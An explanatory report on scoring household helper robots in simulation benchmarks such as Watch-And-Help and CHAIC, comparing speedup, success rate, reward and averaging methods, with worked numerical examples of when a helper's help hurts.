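# How household helper robots are scored, and when their help hurts

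## What is being scored when a robot helps someone at home?

Household helper robots work alongside a person on chores such as laying a table, putting groceries away or loading a dishwasher. Researchers mostly test them in simulation, where one program controls a virtual robot in a virtual home and a second program, or a person at a keyboard, controls the character whose chore it is. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons: trials with real robots and real people raise safety concerns, are expensive, and are hard to scale up or standardise.

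This report calls the character whose chore it is the main agent, whether a real person or a program controls it. The helper is the robot, or the program that would control one, and it is the one being scored. Many robot benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, so that different groups can compare results) measure how well a machine does a job by itself. In tests of household help, the job belongs to the main agent, who could usually finish it alone, so the researcher has to work out what difference the helper made.

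### An episode of Watch-And-Help

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark that much of the later work builds on. The benchmark runs in VirtualHome-Social, a simulator with seven furnished apartments where several characters can act at once. The main agent is called Alice and the helper is called Bob.

Each task has two stages. In the Watch stage, Bob receives one demonstration of Alice doing a chore and has to infer her goal. In the Help stage, the simulator puts both of them in a different apartment, with the objects in new places, and they work together towards the same goal. Copying Alice's movements would not help Bob. If Alice took plates from a kitchen cabinet in the demonstration, for example, the plates in the new apartment may be in another room.

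Bob also works with limited information. Developers may show the helper Alice's true goal during training but not during the test, so Bob carries any wrong inference from the Watch stage into the new apartment. Neither character can see the whole home at once. In the original challenge they do not talk, so Bob cannot ask which glasses Alice wants.

### Goals as checkable statements

For a computer to decide whether a chore is finished, someone has to define "finished" exactly. Puig and colleagues do this with goal predicates, which are checkable statements about the state of the home. Their own example is a table setting:

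`ON(plate, dinnertable):2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable):1`

This means two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. The number after each colon is a count, and the words in brackets name classes of object, so any plate in the apartment will do. A goal has two to eight predicates, drawn from 30 types. This variety allows for differences in taste. One Alice sets out wine glasses and another sets out water glasses, so Bob has to notice which kind his Alice uses.

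The predicates fall into five household activities: setting the dinner table, putting groceries or leftovers in the fridge, preparing a simple meal, washing dishes, and reading a book with snacks or drinks. The predicates are narrower than these names suggest. "Washing dishes" means that plates, forks and glasses are inside the dishwasher. "Preparing a meal" means that items such as a coffee pot, a cupcake or an apple are on the dinner table, and nobody cooks anything. Nearly all of the work is finding objects and carrying them somewhere. The reading activity is a partial exception because it can require that Alice is holding a book and sitting on the sofa. Bob can bring her food, but he cannot sit down for her.

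The helper trains on 1,011 tasks and is tested on two sets of 100 tasks each. Each goal in the first test set comes from a single activity, while each goal in the second mixes predicates from two activities, such as putting groceries in the fridge and washing dishes, which makes the goal harder to infer from one demonstration. The test goals are combinations the helper has not seen in training, and it helps in two of the seven apartments only during testing. Each test task runs five times with different random seeds, and the reported figure is an average.

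### Steps, and when an episode ends

Time is measured in steps. In each step, a character can take one action, such as opening a cabinet, grabbing a plate or putting it down, or walk up to one metre. If Alice is standing at the table and a plate is six metres away, she needs about fourteen steps to fetch it: six to walk there, one to grab the plate, six to walk back and one to put it down. If the plate is in a closed cabinet, opening the door adds another step.

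Steps therefore don't measure elapsed time. Opening a fridge counts the same as walking a metre, and a person who stops to think for half a minute may use no steps. Alice and Bob also act concurrently, so a step in which both are busy counts once, and Bob's work is in effect not counted separately. If he fetches the wine glass while Alice fetches the plates, the count stops when the slower of the two is done.

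An episode ends in success as soon as all the predicates in Alice's goal hold, or in failure if 250 steps pass first. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) keeps this limit in its tests on a variant of Watch-And-Help in which the two agents share a goal and can send each other short messages.

The ending rule depends only on whether the predicates hold at the end, regardless of who put the plates on the table or what else happened along the way. Puig and colleagues programmed Alice to close cabinets and other containers after use, because people generally do so at home, but no goal in the benchmark includes a closed door. A helper could leave every cabinet in the kitchen open and still finish with a perfect result.

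### Who plays the person

In most test episodes Alice is a planning program. It knows its own goal and knows which objects exist, but not where they are, and it cannot see into other rooms or closed containers. At the start it treats every possible location as equally likely. It then repeats the same cycle at every step:

1. It updates its beliefs about where things are, using whatever it can now see.
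2. It picks one arrangement of the home that fits those beliefs and searches for a good order in which to satisfy the remaining predicates.
3. It works backwards from the next predicate to an action it can take immediately.
4. It takes that one action, discards the rest of the plan and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about a twentieth of a second. Replanning this often allows the program to stand in for a person who has company in the house. If Bob has put a plate on the table, Alice sees it and plans to fetch one fewer. If Bob has opened a cabinet and the wine glass is inside, Alice can stop searching the other rooms. If Bob carries off something that Alice had already put in place, she plans to bring it back. A real person would usually form some idea of why Bob is doing these things, but the program does not.

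Puig and colleagues also built an interface that lets real people control Alice, choosing from the same actions and seeing the same parts of the home as a program does. Programs usually control Alice because they are easy to run hundreds of times.

### Help as a difference

To score a helper, a researcher needs the human-alone baseline, which is the result when the main agent does the same task with no helper. Suppose Alice and Bob finish laying the table in 60 steps. Bob was useful if Alice would have needed 90 steps alone, but got in the way if she would have needed only 50.

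Freedman and Williams (2020), in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, define helpfulness in general terms as the cost of a task to the person alone minus its cost to the person and robot together. Their example measures cost in steps. Making a blueberry pie takes a person nine steps alone, but six with a robot that shares the work, for instance by preheating the oven while the person fetches the butter. The robot's helpfulness is therefore three steps. A robot that stands still scores zero, and so does one that does something irrelevant, like fetching spaghetti. The same action can score differently under a different goal, since boiling water would be wasted effort for the pie but would help with a pasta dinner.

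The score can also be negative. Freedman and Williams describe a kitchen robot that keeps dropping flour, glasses and pie plates, so the pie takes longer than it would have without the robot. At the extreme, a robot that cuts the oven's power cord makes it impossible to bake the pie, and its helpfulness is minus infinity.

A robot working alone that tries to load a dishwasher and fails usually scores zero, the same as if it had done nothing. A helper can do worse than no helper because it can spoil someone else's progress. Freedman and Williams attribute negative scores mainly to robots that are hostile or accident-prone. Watch-And-Help adds a less obvious cause, a dexterous helper with the wrong goal. Such a helper can carry the wine glass to the dishwasher, quickly and without breaking it, while Alice is trying to put the same glass on the table.

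### Later test-beds

Several other groups have since built their own versions of the test. These versions differ in who the main agent is and how much the helper knows at the start, but all include a comparison with a person, or a stand-in for one, working alone.

- Online Watch-And-Help, from Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, drops the demonstration, so the helper has to infer the goal while already helping. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, still build on this household setting.
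- Habitat 3.0 pairs a simulated robot with a humanoid character, or with a real person controlling one, and has them move two objects to set places in a house. The robot knows from the start where the objects should go.
- CHAIC, from Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation*, gives the helper a partner with physical limits, such as a wheelchair user, a child who cannot reach high shelves or a frail person moving furniture.
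- PARTNR, from Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *PARTNR*, contains 100,000 tasks in everyday language across 60 simulated houses, and some of them have to happen in a certain order.
- NIABench, from Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Assistance Without Interruption*, fixes the person's sequence of actions in advance, forbids the robot to interrupt it, and counts how many steps the robot saves.

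These differences affect what a good score means. A helper in Habitat 3.0 already has the goal, so it cannot fail by misreading it, whereas in Online Watch-And-Help much of the difficulty is knowing when the evidence is strong enough to act on. PARTNR's evaluation programs check the whole sequence of states, not just the final arrangement. They can therefore detect whether the candles left the dining table before the plates arrived, while Watch-And-Help would accept either order.

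### Three things a score might mean

It is easy to call a helper "helpful" on the strength of any of these tests, but the word covers at least three questions.

A comparison of step counts most directly measures whether the robot's help made the task faster. If setting the table took 60 steps with Bob and would have taken 90 without him, his help saved 30 steps.

The step count doesn't measure whether the robot made the work easier for the person. Sixty steps with a robot could be more tiring than ninety steps of undisturbed work if the person has to walk around it, wait for it to clear a doorway and check what it has put down. They could also be far less tiring if the robot does most of the carrying.

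Was it done as they would have wanted? Any two plates satisfy the predicate, including the two that the person was saving for guests.

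## How do speedup, success rate and cumulative reward work, and when do they disagree?

Watch-And-Help (Puig et al.) scores each helper by success rate, speedup and a cumulative reward that combines the two. A step count alone isn't enough because some episodes never finish. The three scores usually agree when a helper is very good or very bad, but they can disagree when it speeds up most chores and causes a few to fail.

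### The three formulas

The success rate is the share of episodes in which all of Alice's goal predicates hold within 250 steps. It doesn't measure speed, so a success at step 40 counts the same as one at step 249.

Speedup compares the length of the episode with and without Bob:

`speedup = L_alone / L_with_helper − 1`

If Alice needs 100 steps alone and 80 with Bob, the speedup is 100/80 − 1, or 0.25. A speedup of 0 means Bob made no difference, 1 means Alice finished in half the steps, and −0.5 means she took twice as many. Speedup is easy to misread as the share of steps saved, but at 0.25 Bob has saved a fifth of Alice's steps, not a quarter. Puig and colleagues use the same ratio in Online Watch-And-Help.

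The cumulative reward charges 0.004 points for every step and pays one point when the home reaches the goal state. The episode ends at that moment, so Bob can collect the point only once, and the sum reduces to two cases:

`reward = 1 − 0.004 × T`, if the goal is reached at step T

`reward = −1`, if 250 steps pass without success

The −1 is the charge for 250 steps with no payment to set against it.

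Speedup depends on the proportion of steps Bob saves, while the reward depends on the number. Suppose Bob cuts one chore from 100 steps to 80 and another from 200 to 160. The speedup is 0.25 for both, but the reward rises by 0.08 for the first chore (from 0.60 to 0.68) and by 0.16 for the second (from 0.20 to 0.36), where he saved twice as many steps. A researcher who wants to know how well Bob shares work will probably prefer the proportion, since a longer chore gives him more steps to save. Alice may care more about the total, because saving 40 steps helps her more than saving 20.

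The reward also drops sharply at the step limit. Success at step 250 earns 0 and failure earns −1, so missing the limit by one step lowers the reward by a whole point. If Alice finished in one step instead of 250, the reward would rise by slightly less than that, 0.996. A real person would hardly notice whether the table was ready at step 250 or step 251.

### What the step limit hides

A simulation needs a step limit because if Alice wants a wine glass on the table and Bob wants it in the dishwasher, two programs can move the glass back and forth forever. But the limit distorts the speedup, because a failed episode stops at 250 steps no matter how long it would otherwise have run. The examples below are invented and count every failed episode as 250 steps.

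| Steps alone, without a limit | Steps with helper, without a limit | True speedup | Speedup under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| 100 | 1,000 | −0.90 | −0.60 |
| 240 | 1,000 | −0.76 | −0.04 |
| 400 | 1,000 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 400 | 200 | +1.00 | +0.25 |

The lowest speedup an episode can record is L_alone/250 − 1. For a chore that takes Alice 100 steps alone, that is −0.60. For one that takes her 240 steps, it is −0.04, even if the helper would make the chore four times as long. The 250-step limit obscures the most harm on long chores, where she would probably most like help.

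Success rate and cumulative reward catch some of what speedup misses. In the 240-step example, a success turns into a failure, and the reward falls from 0.04 to −1. But they don't show the harm when Bob stretches a 400-step chore to 1,000 steps. Alice doesn't finish that chore within the limit either alone or with Bob, so all three scores are the same with him as without him.

The limit can also hide benefits. In the last row, Bob halves the length of the chore, but Alice's solo attempt counts as 250 steps instead of 400, so the speedup leaves out most of his contribution.

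Puig and colleagues probably count a failed episode as 250 steps when they average speedup, because their definition uses the length of the episode and a failed episode lasts 250 steps. But they don't state this in the paper, and the instructions published with their code list the test scripts and the 250-step setting without explaining the average. They may instead average only over successful episodes, which would leave out Bob's worst results.

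### One failure in ten

A small example shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose ten chores each take Alice 100 steps alone. With a helper, nine take 60 steps and one fails, which counts as 250 steps.

| | Alone | With helper |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 90% |
| Average steps | 100 | 79 |
| Mean speedup | 0 | +0.54 |
| Mean reward | 0.600 | 0.584 |

Each of the nine quick chores has a speedup of 100/60 − 1, or about 0.67, and the failed chore has a speedup of 100/250 − 1, or −0.60. The average speedup across the ten chores is 0.54. The robot earns a reward of 0.76 for each quick chore and −1 for the failed one, so the average reward is 0.584.

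The helper is excellent by speedup, but its success rate shows that it spoiled one chore in ten that Alice could have finished without it. The cumulative reward is slightly lower than it would be with no helper. If the researcher averaged speedup over successful episodes only, the result would rise to +0.67, so the failure would improve the helper's score.

Mean speedup can also be negative while success rate and mean reward rise. Suppose Alice alone finishes nine chores in 100 steps each and fails the tenth. With a different helper, the nine take 120 steps each, but the tenth succeeds at step 200. Mean speedup is about −0.13, yet the success rate rises from 90% to 100% and the mean reward from 0.440 to 0.488, because the helper makes the tenth chore possible.

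### The multi-activity test

Something close to the first example happened in Watch-And-Help. On the second test set, where each goal mixes two activities, Alice alone succeeded in 95.4% of episodes. Puig and colleagues also paired her with helpers that had to infer the goal. With the best of these, which uses the same kind of planner as Alice, the success rate fell to 88.6%, while the speedup was +0.21.

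The drop of 6.8 percentage points in success rate is large compared with how rarely Alice failed alone. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, the rates correspond to 23 failures in 500 episodes without Bob and 57 with him. With Bob, the average episode was faster, but the number of unfinished chores more than doubled.

Repeated runs matter here because a single run through the 100 tasks would have produced only about five solo failures, too few for a reliable comparison. *MindZero* (Zhang et al.) also averages over three runs of each household episode to reduce variance.

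Puig and colleagues attribute the weaker result to Bob's goal inference. On single-activity goals, its precision (the share of the predicates Bob inferred that were in Alice's goal) was 0.85, and its recall (the share of Alice's predicates that he found) was 0.96. On the mixed goals, precision fell to 0.68 and recall to 0.64. False predicates probably do more harm than missed ones. Alice can satisfy a missed predicate herself, as she would have without Bob, but a false one may lead him to carry off an object that she needs somewhere else.

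The uncertainty about failed episodes also affects the +0.21 average speedup. If that average covers only successful episodes, the figure for all episodes can be at most about +0.19, because an episode that fails with Bob can't have a positive speedup. It could be much lower if Alice alone would have quickly finished the chores that failed with Bob. If the average already counts failures as 250 steps, +0.21 is the figure for all episodes, and the average speedup for successful episodes was higher.

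### Why plot success against speedup?

Puig and colleagues plot their main results on the single-activity test set with success rate on the horizontal axis and speedup on the vertical axis. The reference point is Alice working alone, with a speedup of zero and her own success rate. They write that an effective Bob should fall to the upper right of that point, meaning he has improved both scores. If Bob falls to the lower left, he has made both worse.

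In the other two directions, one score improves while the other gets worse. The planner's result on the multi-activity set would sit above and to the left of Alice, because the help was faster but less reliable. The second invented helper, which rescued the hard chore, would sit below and to the right of her. The plot doesn't rank either of them against no helper, but it keeps the trade-off visible, so readers can decide how much the extra failures matter. In their conference slides, Puig and colleagues list only speedup and success rate and leave out the reward.

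### Does a combined reward settle it?

The cumulative reward does produce a ranking. Averaged over a set of episodes, with failures counted as 250 steps, the formula can be rearranged:

`mean reward = success rate − average steps / 250`

In the ten-chore example, Alice alone gets 1 − 100/250, or 0.600, and with the helper she gets 0.9 − 79/250, or 0.584. These match the averages in the table.

The formula trades finished chores against steps at a fixed rate. One extra finished chore is worth 250 steps, so one percentage point on the success rate is worth 2.5 steps off the average. The rate comes from the penalty of 0.004 (1/250) per step, which conveniently makes the reward run from −1 to 1. Puig and colleagues don't argue that an unfinished chore is as bad for a person as 250 steps of work, and there is no obvious reason why it should be.

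A modest change to the weights can determine whether the helper raises or lowers the average reward. Suppose success were worth 0.8 points instead of 1, with the same penalty per step. In the ten-chore example, Alice would average 0.400 alone and 0.404 with the helper, so the helper would now raise the average slightly. The two averages are equal when success is worth 0.84 points, which makes an unfinished chore as bad as 210 extra steps.

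Changing the step limit can also reverse the result. Suppose the failed chore would have finished at step 300, and the researcher allows 500 steps instead of 250 but keeps the original reward for finishing and penalty per step. The success rate returns to 100%, the average is 84 steps, and the mean reward is 0.664 with the helper, compared with 0.600 alone. The helper behaves the same way in both tests, except that the longer limit gives it time to finish.

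The multi-activity result is close enough to break-even that the reward could have gone up or down. By the formula, a drop of 6.8 points in the success rate cancels out a saving of 17 steps per episode. Puig and colleagues report the success rates and the speedup for this test set, but not the average step counts. If Alice needed 120 steps on average and Bob's speedup were the same in every episode, he would save about 21 steps and the reward would go up. If she needed 80 steps, he would save about 14 and the reward would go down.

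Puig and colleagues use different weights when they train a helper. Their learning-based Bob earns 2 points whenever he or Alice satisfies a predicate and loses 0.1 per step, so each predicate is worth 20 steps. Frequent small rewards make learning easier because Bob gets feedback long before the whole chore is done. For scoring, the right weights would depend on the household and the chore, since groceries left out of the fridge may spoil but a half-loaded dishwasher can usually wait until tomorrow.

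A combined reward therefore hides a choice of weights and doesn't resolve the disagreement between speedup and success rate. It is still useful when a program needs a single number to maximise, and in the ten-chore example it shows a problem that speedup alone would have missed. But readers can judge the weighting only if the success rate and step counts are reported with it.

### Credit for unfinished work

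All three scores treat every failure alike. If Alice wants six things on the table and five are there at step 250, the episode counts as a failure with a reward of −1, just as it would if the table were empty. Several later benchmarks give partial credit.

In PARTNR, Chang and colleagues measure percent complete, the share of a task's required conditions that the agents satisfied while respecting constraints such as the order of events. Tasks have 4.7 conditions on average, and a task counts as a success only if percent complete reaches 100%. *Smart Help* (2024), a study of robot assistance that gives each agent at most 30 steps, uses a similar score. It divides the combined number of goals completed by the main agent and the helper by the total number of goals in the task.

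Partial credit shows how close a failed episode came to success. In the hardest PARTNR setting, where the robot relies on imperfect learned skills and on what its cameras can see, the success rate was 30% and average percent complete was 56%. Since every success counts as 100%, the failed episodes must have averaged about 37% of the task completed.

The repair matters even more when the person can rarely finish the task. CHAIC, where the main agent may be a wheelchair user or a child, measures the transport rate, which is the share of target objects the pair has moved to the right place when time runs out. The limit is 3,000 simulated frames for most tasks and 1,500 for moving furniture. Working alone, the main agent moved between 7% and 53% of the objects on average, depending on the task. Even a helper that knew the goal and could identify every object (an oracle) raised the average to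 no more than 82%.

On tasks like these, success rates would be low with any helper. Speedup would often be zero, because both the solo and assisted attempts would run to the limit. The transport rate still differs between helpers. In the furniture task, a frail person has to get five pieces onto a truck. Alone, the simulated person moved 17% of them on average, less than one piece. With the better helpers, the pair moved about 70%, or three and a half pieces.

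Partial credit can also show when a helper does harm. When a child had to put things in a high place, the child moved 28% of the objects alone, and the child and a helper based on GPT-4o, a model that takes images as well as text, moved 26% together. A success rate close to zero might not have shown this small difference. Du and colleagues also express the change as a fraction of the larger of the two transport rates.

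These scores also involve a choice of weights. Percent complete weights every condition equally, so a missing fork lowers the score as much as a missing main course. In the ten-chore example, suppose the failed chore had met four of its five conditions when time ran out. The success rate falls by ten percentage points, but average percent complete falls by only two. The two-point drop is fair if Alice can easily put out the last fork herself, but it understates the failure if the missing item was the point of the chore.

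The transport rate gives no credit for work in progress, so a chair one metre from the truck counts the same as a chair nobody has touched. Du and colleagues found that helpers based on language models often underestimated how long it would take to reach the destination, and ran out of time with objects still in their hands. The simulated person in CHAIC plans around the time limit by taking any target object it is carrying straight to the destination once less than a quarter of the time is left.

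Speedup measures how long a fixed amount of work takes, while the transport rate measures how much work gets done in a fixed time. If most episodes finish, the transport rate stops being informative, because a chore completed with 2,000 frames to spare gets the same 100% as one completed at the last moment. *Smart Help* also reports success weighted by path length, a score from research on robot navigation. In its usual form, a failure scores zero and a success scores less the further the robot's route exceeds the shortest possible one. A success by a very long route therefore scores only a little higher than a failure, without the sharp drop found in the Watch-And-Help reward.

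Results from PARTNR show why partial credit needs to be reported with a step count. Chang and colleagues had one language-model program do the tasks alone, then had two such programs share them, one controlling the robot and the other the simulated person. The success rate was 73% in both cases, and percent complete was 85% with one program and 86% with two. But the average number of simulation steps rose from 2,519 to 3,295, a speedup of about −0.24 if calculated from the two averages.

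Step counts in PARTNR also need care, because an episode can end before time runs out. It stops when both agents declare they have finished, even if they are wrong, or when a program has made 50 planning decisions. A pair that stops early can therefore fail in very few steps, whereas a failure in Watch-And-Help always takes the full 250.

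## What should a helper's result be compared with, and how should tasks be averaged?

Every helper's score depends on a comparison, usually with the main agent doing the same chores alone. Researchers have to decide how to express the difference on each chore, how to combine the chores into one figure, and whether working alone is the right comparison. Any of these decisions can change whether a helper appears to help.

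### Helpfulness and its variants

The helpfulness score from Freedman and Williams, cost alone minus cost together, works with whatever cost the researcher wants to reduce, such as steps or seconds. They also define two variants:

`relative helpfulness = (cost alone − cost together) / cost alone`

`normalised helpfulness = (cost alone − cost together) / (cost alone − lowest possible cost together)`

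Their blueberry pie takes nine steps alone and six with the robot, so the relative helpfulness is 3/9, or one third. The speedup for the same pie is 9/6 − 1, or 0.5. The two ratios differ because relative helpfulness divides by the steps taken alone and speedup divides by the steps taken with the robot. If S is the speedup, then:

`relative helpfulness = 1 − L_with_helper / L_alone = 1 − 1/(1 + S) = S/(1 + S)`

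For the pie, 0.5/1.5 gives one third again.

On a single chore, the two scores always rank helpers in the same order, but they behave differently when averaged. Speedup can't fall below −1 and has no upper limit, so large gains dominate its average. Relative helpfulness can't rise above 1 and has no lower limit, so large losses dominate its average.

Normalised helpfulness measures the steps a robot saves as a share of the most it could have saved. Freedman and Williams simulated a toy kitchen in which making a dish means stacking its ingredients in the right order. In a tidy kitchen, a sugar cookie takes six steps alone and four with the best possible teamwork. In a cluttered kitchen, where other things must be moved first, it takes ten steps alone and six with the best possible teamwork. The robot's relative helpfulness is 0.33 in the tidy kitchen and 0.40 in the cluttered one, although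 it could not have done better in either. Its normalised helpfulness is 1 in both. A robot that cut the cluttered task only to eight steps would have a normalised helpfulness of 0.5, because it saved two of the four steps it could have saved.

The score is difficult to compute because it requires finding the best possible joint plan. A computer can search for that plan when there are twelve items on a counter, but the search is much harder in an apartment where neither Alice nor Bob knows which room the plates are in. The score is also undefined for chores that a helper can't shorten, because the denominator is zero.

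### Two chores and several verdicts

Suppose two chores each take Alice 100 steps alone. With Bob, one takes 50 steps and the other takes 200.

| Score | First chore | Second chore | Both chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup, averaged | +1.00 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Relative helpfulness, averaged | +0.50 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| Geometric mean of L_alone/L_with_helper | 2 | 0.5 | 1 (no change) |
| Speedup from total steps | 100 → 50 | 100 → 200 | 200 → 250, or −0.20 |

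Bob is helpful, harmful or irrelevant depending on the row. The −0.25 and the −0.20 describe the same outcome. Alice spends 50 extra steps, which is a quarter of 200 and a fifth of 250. The mean speedup is positive even though Alice's chores took longer overall.

Now suppose the baseline is Alice working with Bob, and the researcher measures the effect of removing him. The first chore goes from 50 steps to 100, a speedup of −0.50, and the second goes from 200 to 100, a speedup of +1.00. The mean is again +0.25, so by this score Alice gets 25% faster whether Bob is added or removed.

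Watch-And-Help reports the average speedup across episodes, so its +0.21 for the planner on the multi-activity test set doesn't by itself show that Bob saved Alice any steps in total.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, use a different score called efficiency improvement. It is the change in the result from working alone to working together, divided by the larger of the two results. They divide by the larger one for numerical stability, since dividing by a number close to zero produces enormous scores. They built a helper called CoELA, which uses the language model GPT-4 to plan and to write messages to its partner, and tested it on ten chores in a version of Watch-And-Help that allows conversation.

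For step counts, this means efficiency improvement always equals whichever of the two ratios above is closer to zero. When Bob saves steps, Alice's solo count is the larger number, and efficiency improvement equals relative helpfulness. When he adds steps, the assisted count is larger, and efficiency improvement equals speedup. In the two-chore example, the scores are +0.5 and −0.5, so the average is zero.

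The geometric mean also shows no change here, but the two measures don't always agree. If three chores each take 100 steps alone and take 25, 200 and 200 steps with Bob, the geometric mean still shows no change, while the average efficiency improvement is about −0.08.

Scores from different papers are easy to confuse for this reason. In CoELA's tests, the planner that plays Alice averaged 111 steps alone and 59 with CoELA. Zhang and colleagues report this as a 45% efficiency improvement, while the speedup calculated from the same two averages is 0.88. Someone who saw only these two scores could easily think they came from different helpers, one twice as good as the other.

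### What computer engineers learned about averages

Computer engineers have argued about this problem for forty years, because they also want one number to summarize a machine's results on a set of programs. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that the ordinary arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions when each result is a ratio to some baseline. They recommended the geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios together and takes the nth root. Its main attraction is that it stays consistent when the baseline is swapped. A geometric mean of 2 becomes 0.5, so it can't make both adding and removing Bob look like improvements.

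Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". In one of his examples, one computer runs two programs in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and another runs them in 10 seconds and 100 seconds. The geometric means are identical, yet the first computer takes 1,001 seconds to finish both programs and the second takes 110. Smith advises adding up the times before dividing by a baseline, if dividing at all.

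*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) argues that the right average depends on what the researcher wants to reduce. If a 10% saving matters equally on every task, long or short, the geometric mean is appropriate. If every second saved matters equally, the researcher should use the arithmetic mean of the times or a harmonic mean of the speed ratios. The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the ratios and then takes the reciprocal of the result. The two chores' ratios of 2 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 0.8, which matches the −0.20 from total steps. When the chores differ in length, weighting each ratio by that chore's solo steps keeps the match exact.

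Nematallah criticises Smith's approach for assuming that a computer runs the test programs one after another. The criticism is fair for unrelated programs, but the assumption fits a household fairly well, since Alice does the dishes and then puts the groceries away, and both chores use up steps in the same evening. Averages of ratios can mislead her when the chores differ in length. Suppose Bob stretches a 10-step chore to 20 steps and cuts a 200-step chore to 150. Mean relative helpfulness is −0.375, although he has saved her 40 steps overall. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) makes the same criticism of averaging the speedups of a three-second program and a three-day program.

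Total steps are therefore the better default for a claim about how much time a helper saves, but the total is only as realistic as the mix of chores. Watch-And-Help draws its goals from five activities without regard to how often people do them, and a household that washes dishes daily and rarely reads on the sofa would need different weights. The geometric mean of speedups is easier to defend for a claim about how well a helper shares work in general, because the length of each test chore is then just a result of how the benchmark was designed. There is little reason to use the arithmetic mean of speedups for either claim.

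The choice of average still changes rankings in current benchmarks. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how much AI agents can speed up existing software, ranks GPT-6 Astra first on its main score, which follows the average reduction in running time. By geometric mean, Hy4-Preview comes first, with programs running 2.13 times as fast. When it compares averages, the benchmark also treats any slower or incorrect program as if the agent had changed nothing. This is reasonable for software, because the user can keep the old version. But Alice can't undo the 100 extra steps that Bob caused on the second chore. If a researcher counted that chore as 100 steps, Bob's help would appear to reduce the total from 200 steps to 150, a speedup of +0.33.

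Researchers need to state which type of average they used. Nematallah found that most of the work presented in 2023 at MICRO, a leading computer-architecture conference, did not identify it.

### When the person cannot finish alone

All of these ratios need a solo result, and some people can't do the chore alone. Freedman and Williams give the example of someone who always burns the pie, helped by a robot that never does. The solo cost is infinite, so the helpfulness is infinite, and one such pie makes the average infinite regardless of what happens on the other chores. Relative helpfulness becomes infinity divided by infinity. If the solo time is finite but grows very long, relative helpfulness approaches 1, whether the pie takes an hour or all day with the robot.

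The people who most need help are therefore the ones for whom these scores work worst. CHAIC is a benchmark built around them. Du and colleagues created four simulated characters with physical limits:

- A child 1.2 metres tall can reach up to 1.5 metres.
- A wheelchair user can reach between 0.25 and 1.5 metres, and furniture can block the way.
- A frail person has one sixth of the usual strength.
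- A person walking a bicycle moves slowly and has a child along who may run off.

The limits are soft, so the child can sometimes reach a shelf at 1.7 metres, with a probability that falls exponentially as the shelf gets higher. The helper doesn't know which objects its partner wants or what the partner's limits are, and has to work out both from its camera images. There are eight tasks, including one with an unrestricted partner, and each has 12 test episodes.

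CHAIC also reports efficiency improvement, but computes it from the transport rate (the share of target objects moved in time). It divides the difference between the rates with and without the helper by the larger of the two, which keeps the score between −1 and 1 even when the person moves nothing alone.

That stability also means the score can't distinguish between small and large amounts of help for the people who can do least. If a wheelchair user moves no objects alone, efficiency improvement is +1 whether the pair moves one object or ten. This probably explains an odd result on the task where obstacles block most of the doorways. The pair moved 42% of the objects with a GPT-4 helper that also had a program for recognising the partner's actions, and 60% with an oracle helper. Yet the GPT-4 helper had the higher efficiency improvement, 0.89 against 0.87. The average transport rates would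 give about 0.83 for the GPT-4 helper and 0.88 for the oracle, so Du and colleagues seem to have calculated the score for each episode and then averaged.

Several helpers scored below zero. In the main results, a helper acting at random did so on three of the eight tasks, though never below −0.05. The GPT-4o helper scored −0.20 when a child had to put things in a high place. Two trained helpers did much worse. One that learned by trial and error had negative scores on six tasks, and one based on the *Smart Help* method had them on five, with scores as low as −0.28. The rule-based helper, the GPT-4 helper and the oracle never scored below zero.

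Some of these negative scores are weak evidence of harm. The GPT-4o helper's −0.20 reflects a fall of only two percentage points in the transport rate, and the standard error of each rate (roughly, how much it would typically vary if the test were repeated) is five points. For the trained helpers, Du and colleagues write that results on most tasks were similar to having no helper. That seems to understate the harm on the task where the containers are out of the child's reach. The child moved 38% of the objects alone, but only 28% with the trial-and-error helper and 26% with the other. The standard error of the solo result on that task is about three points, so a fall of ten or twelve points is unlikely to be due to chance.

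### What should a helper have to beat?

Comparing results with and without a helper shows whether the helper was useful, but not why. A robot might be useful because it understood what Alice wanted, or simply because two can do more work than one. Other comparisons help to separate these explanations.

The weakest baseline is a helper that does nothing. In simulation it scores zero unless it gets in the way, for example by standing in a doorway. In a real kitchen, even a switched-off robot takes up floor space, so an idle robot is a slightly different baseline from no robot.

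A helper that acts at random is harder to beat than it sounds. In Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues found no significant difference between Alice working alone and Alice with a random Bob (p = 0.17). If random actions made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time. This doesn't prove that the two are equal, and on some chores a random Bob did save time. When he opened cabinets at random, Alice could see what was inside and stop searching. A helper that improves on no help only by opening cabinets hasn't shown that it understands her goal.

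Puig and colleagues also trained a helper entirely by trial and error, and it did no better than the random one. It usually picked up the right object and then failed to put it in the right place.

Oracles are at the other end of the scale, and Watch-And-Help has two. In one, Bob knows Alice's true goal and the location of everything in the apartment. In the other, Alice also knows where everything is. The first shows how much an ideally informed helper could do for an ordinary Alice. The second partly measures how much faster Alice is when she doesn't have to search, which counts as Bob's help only if he tells her where things are.

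A researcher can approximate normalised helpfulness by using an oracle's result in place of the best possible one. The last column below shows this approximation for four CHAIC tasks, calculated by dividing the GPT-4 helper's gain over no helper by the oracle's gain.

| Partner and task | Alone | Random helper | GPT-4 helper | Oracle | Share of oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No physical limits | 53% | 52% | 65% | 77% | 50% |
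| Wheelchair user, obstacles | 7% | 21% | 42% | 60% | 66% |
| Child, high destination | 28% | 33% | 36% | 61% | 24% |
| Frail person, furniture | 17% | 48% | 69% | 76% | 88% |

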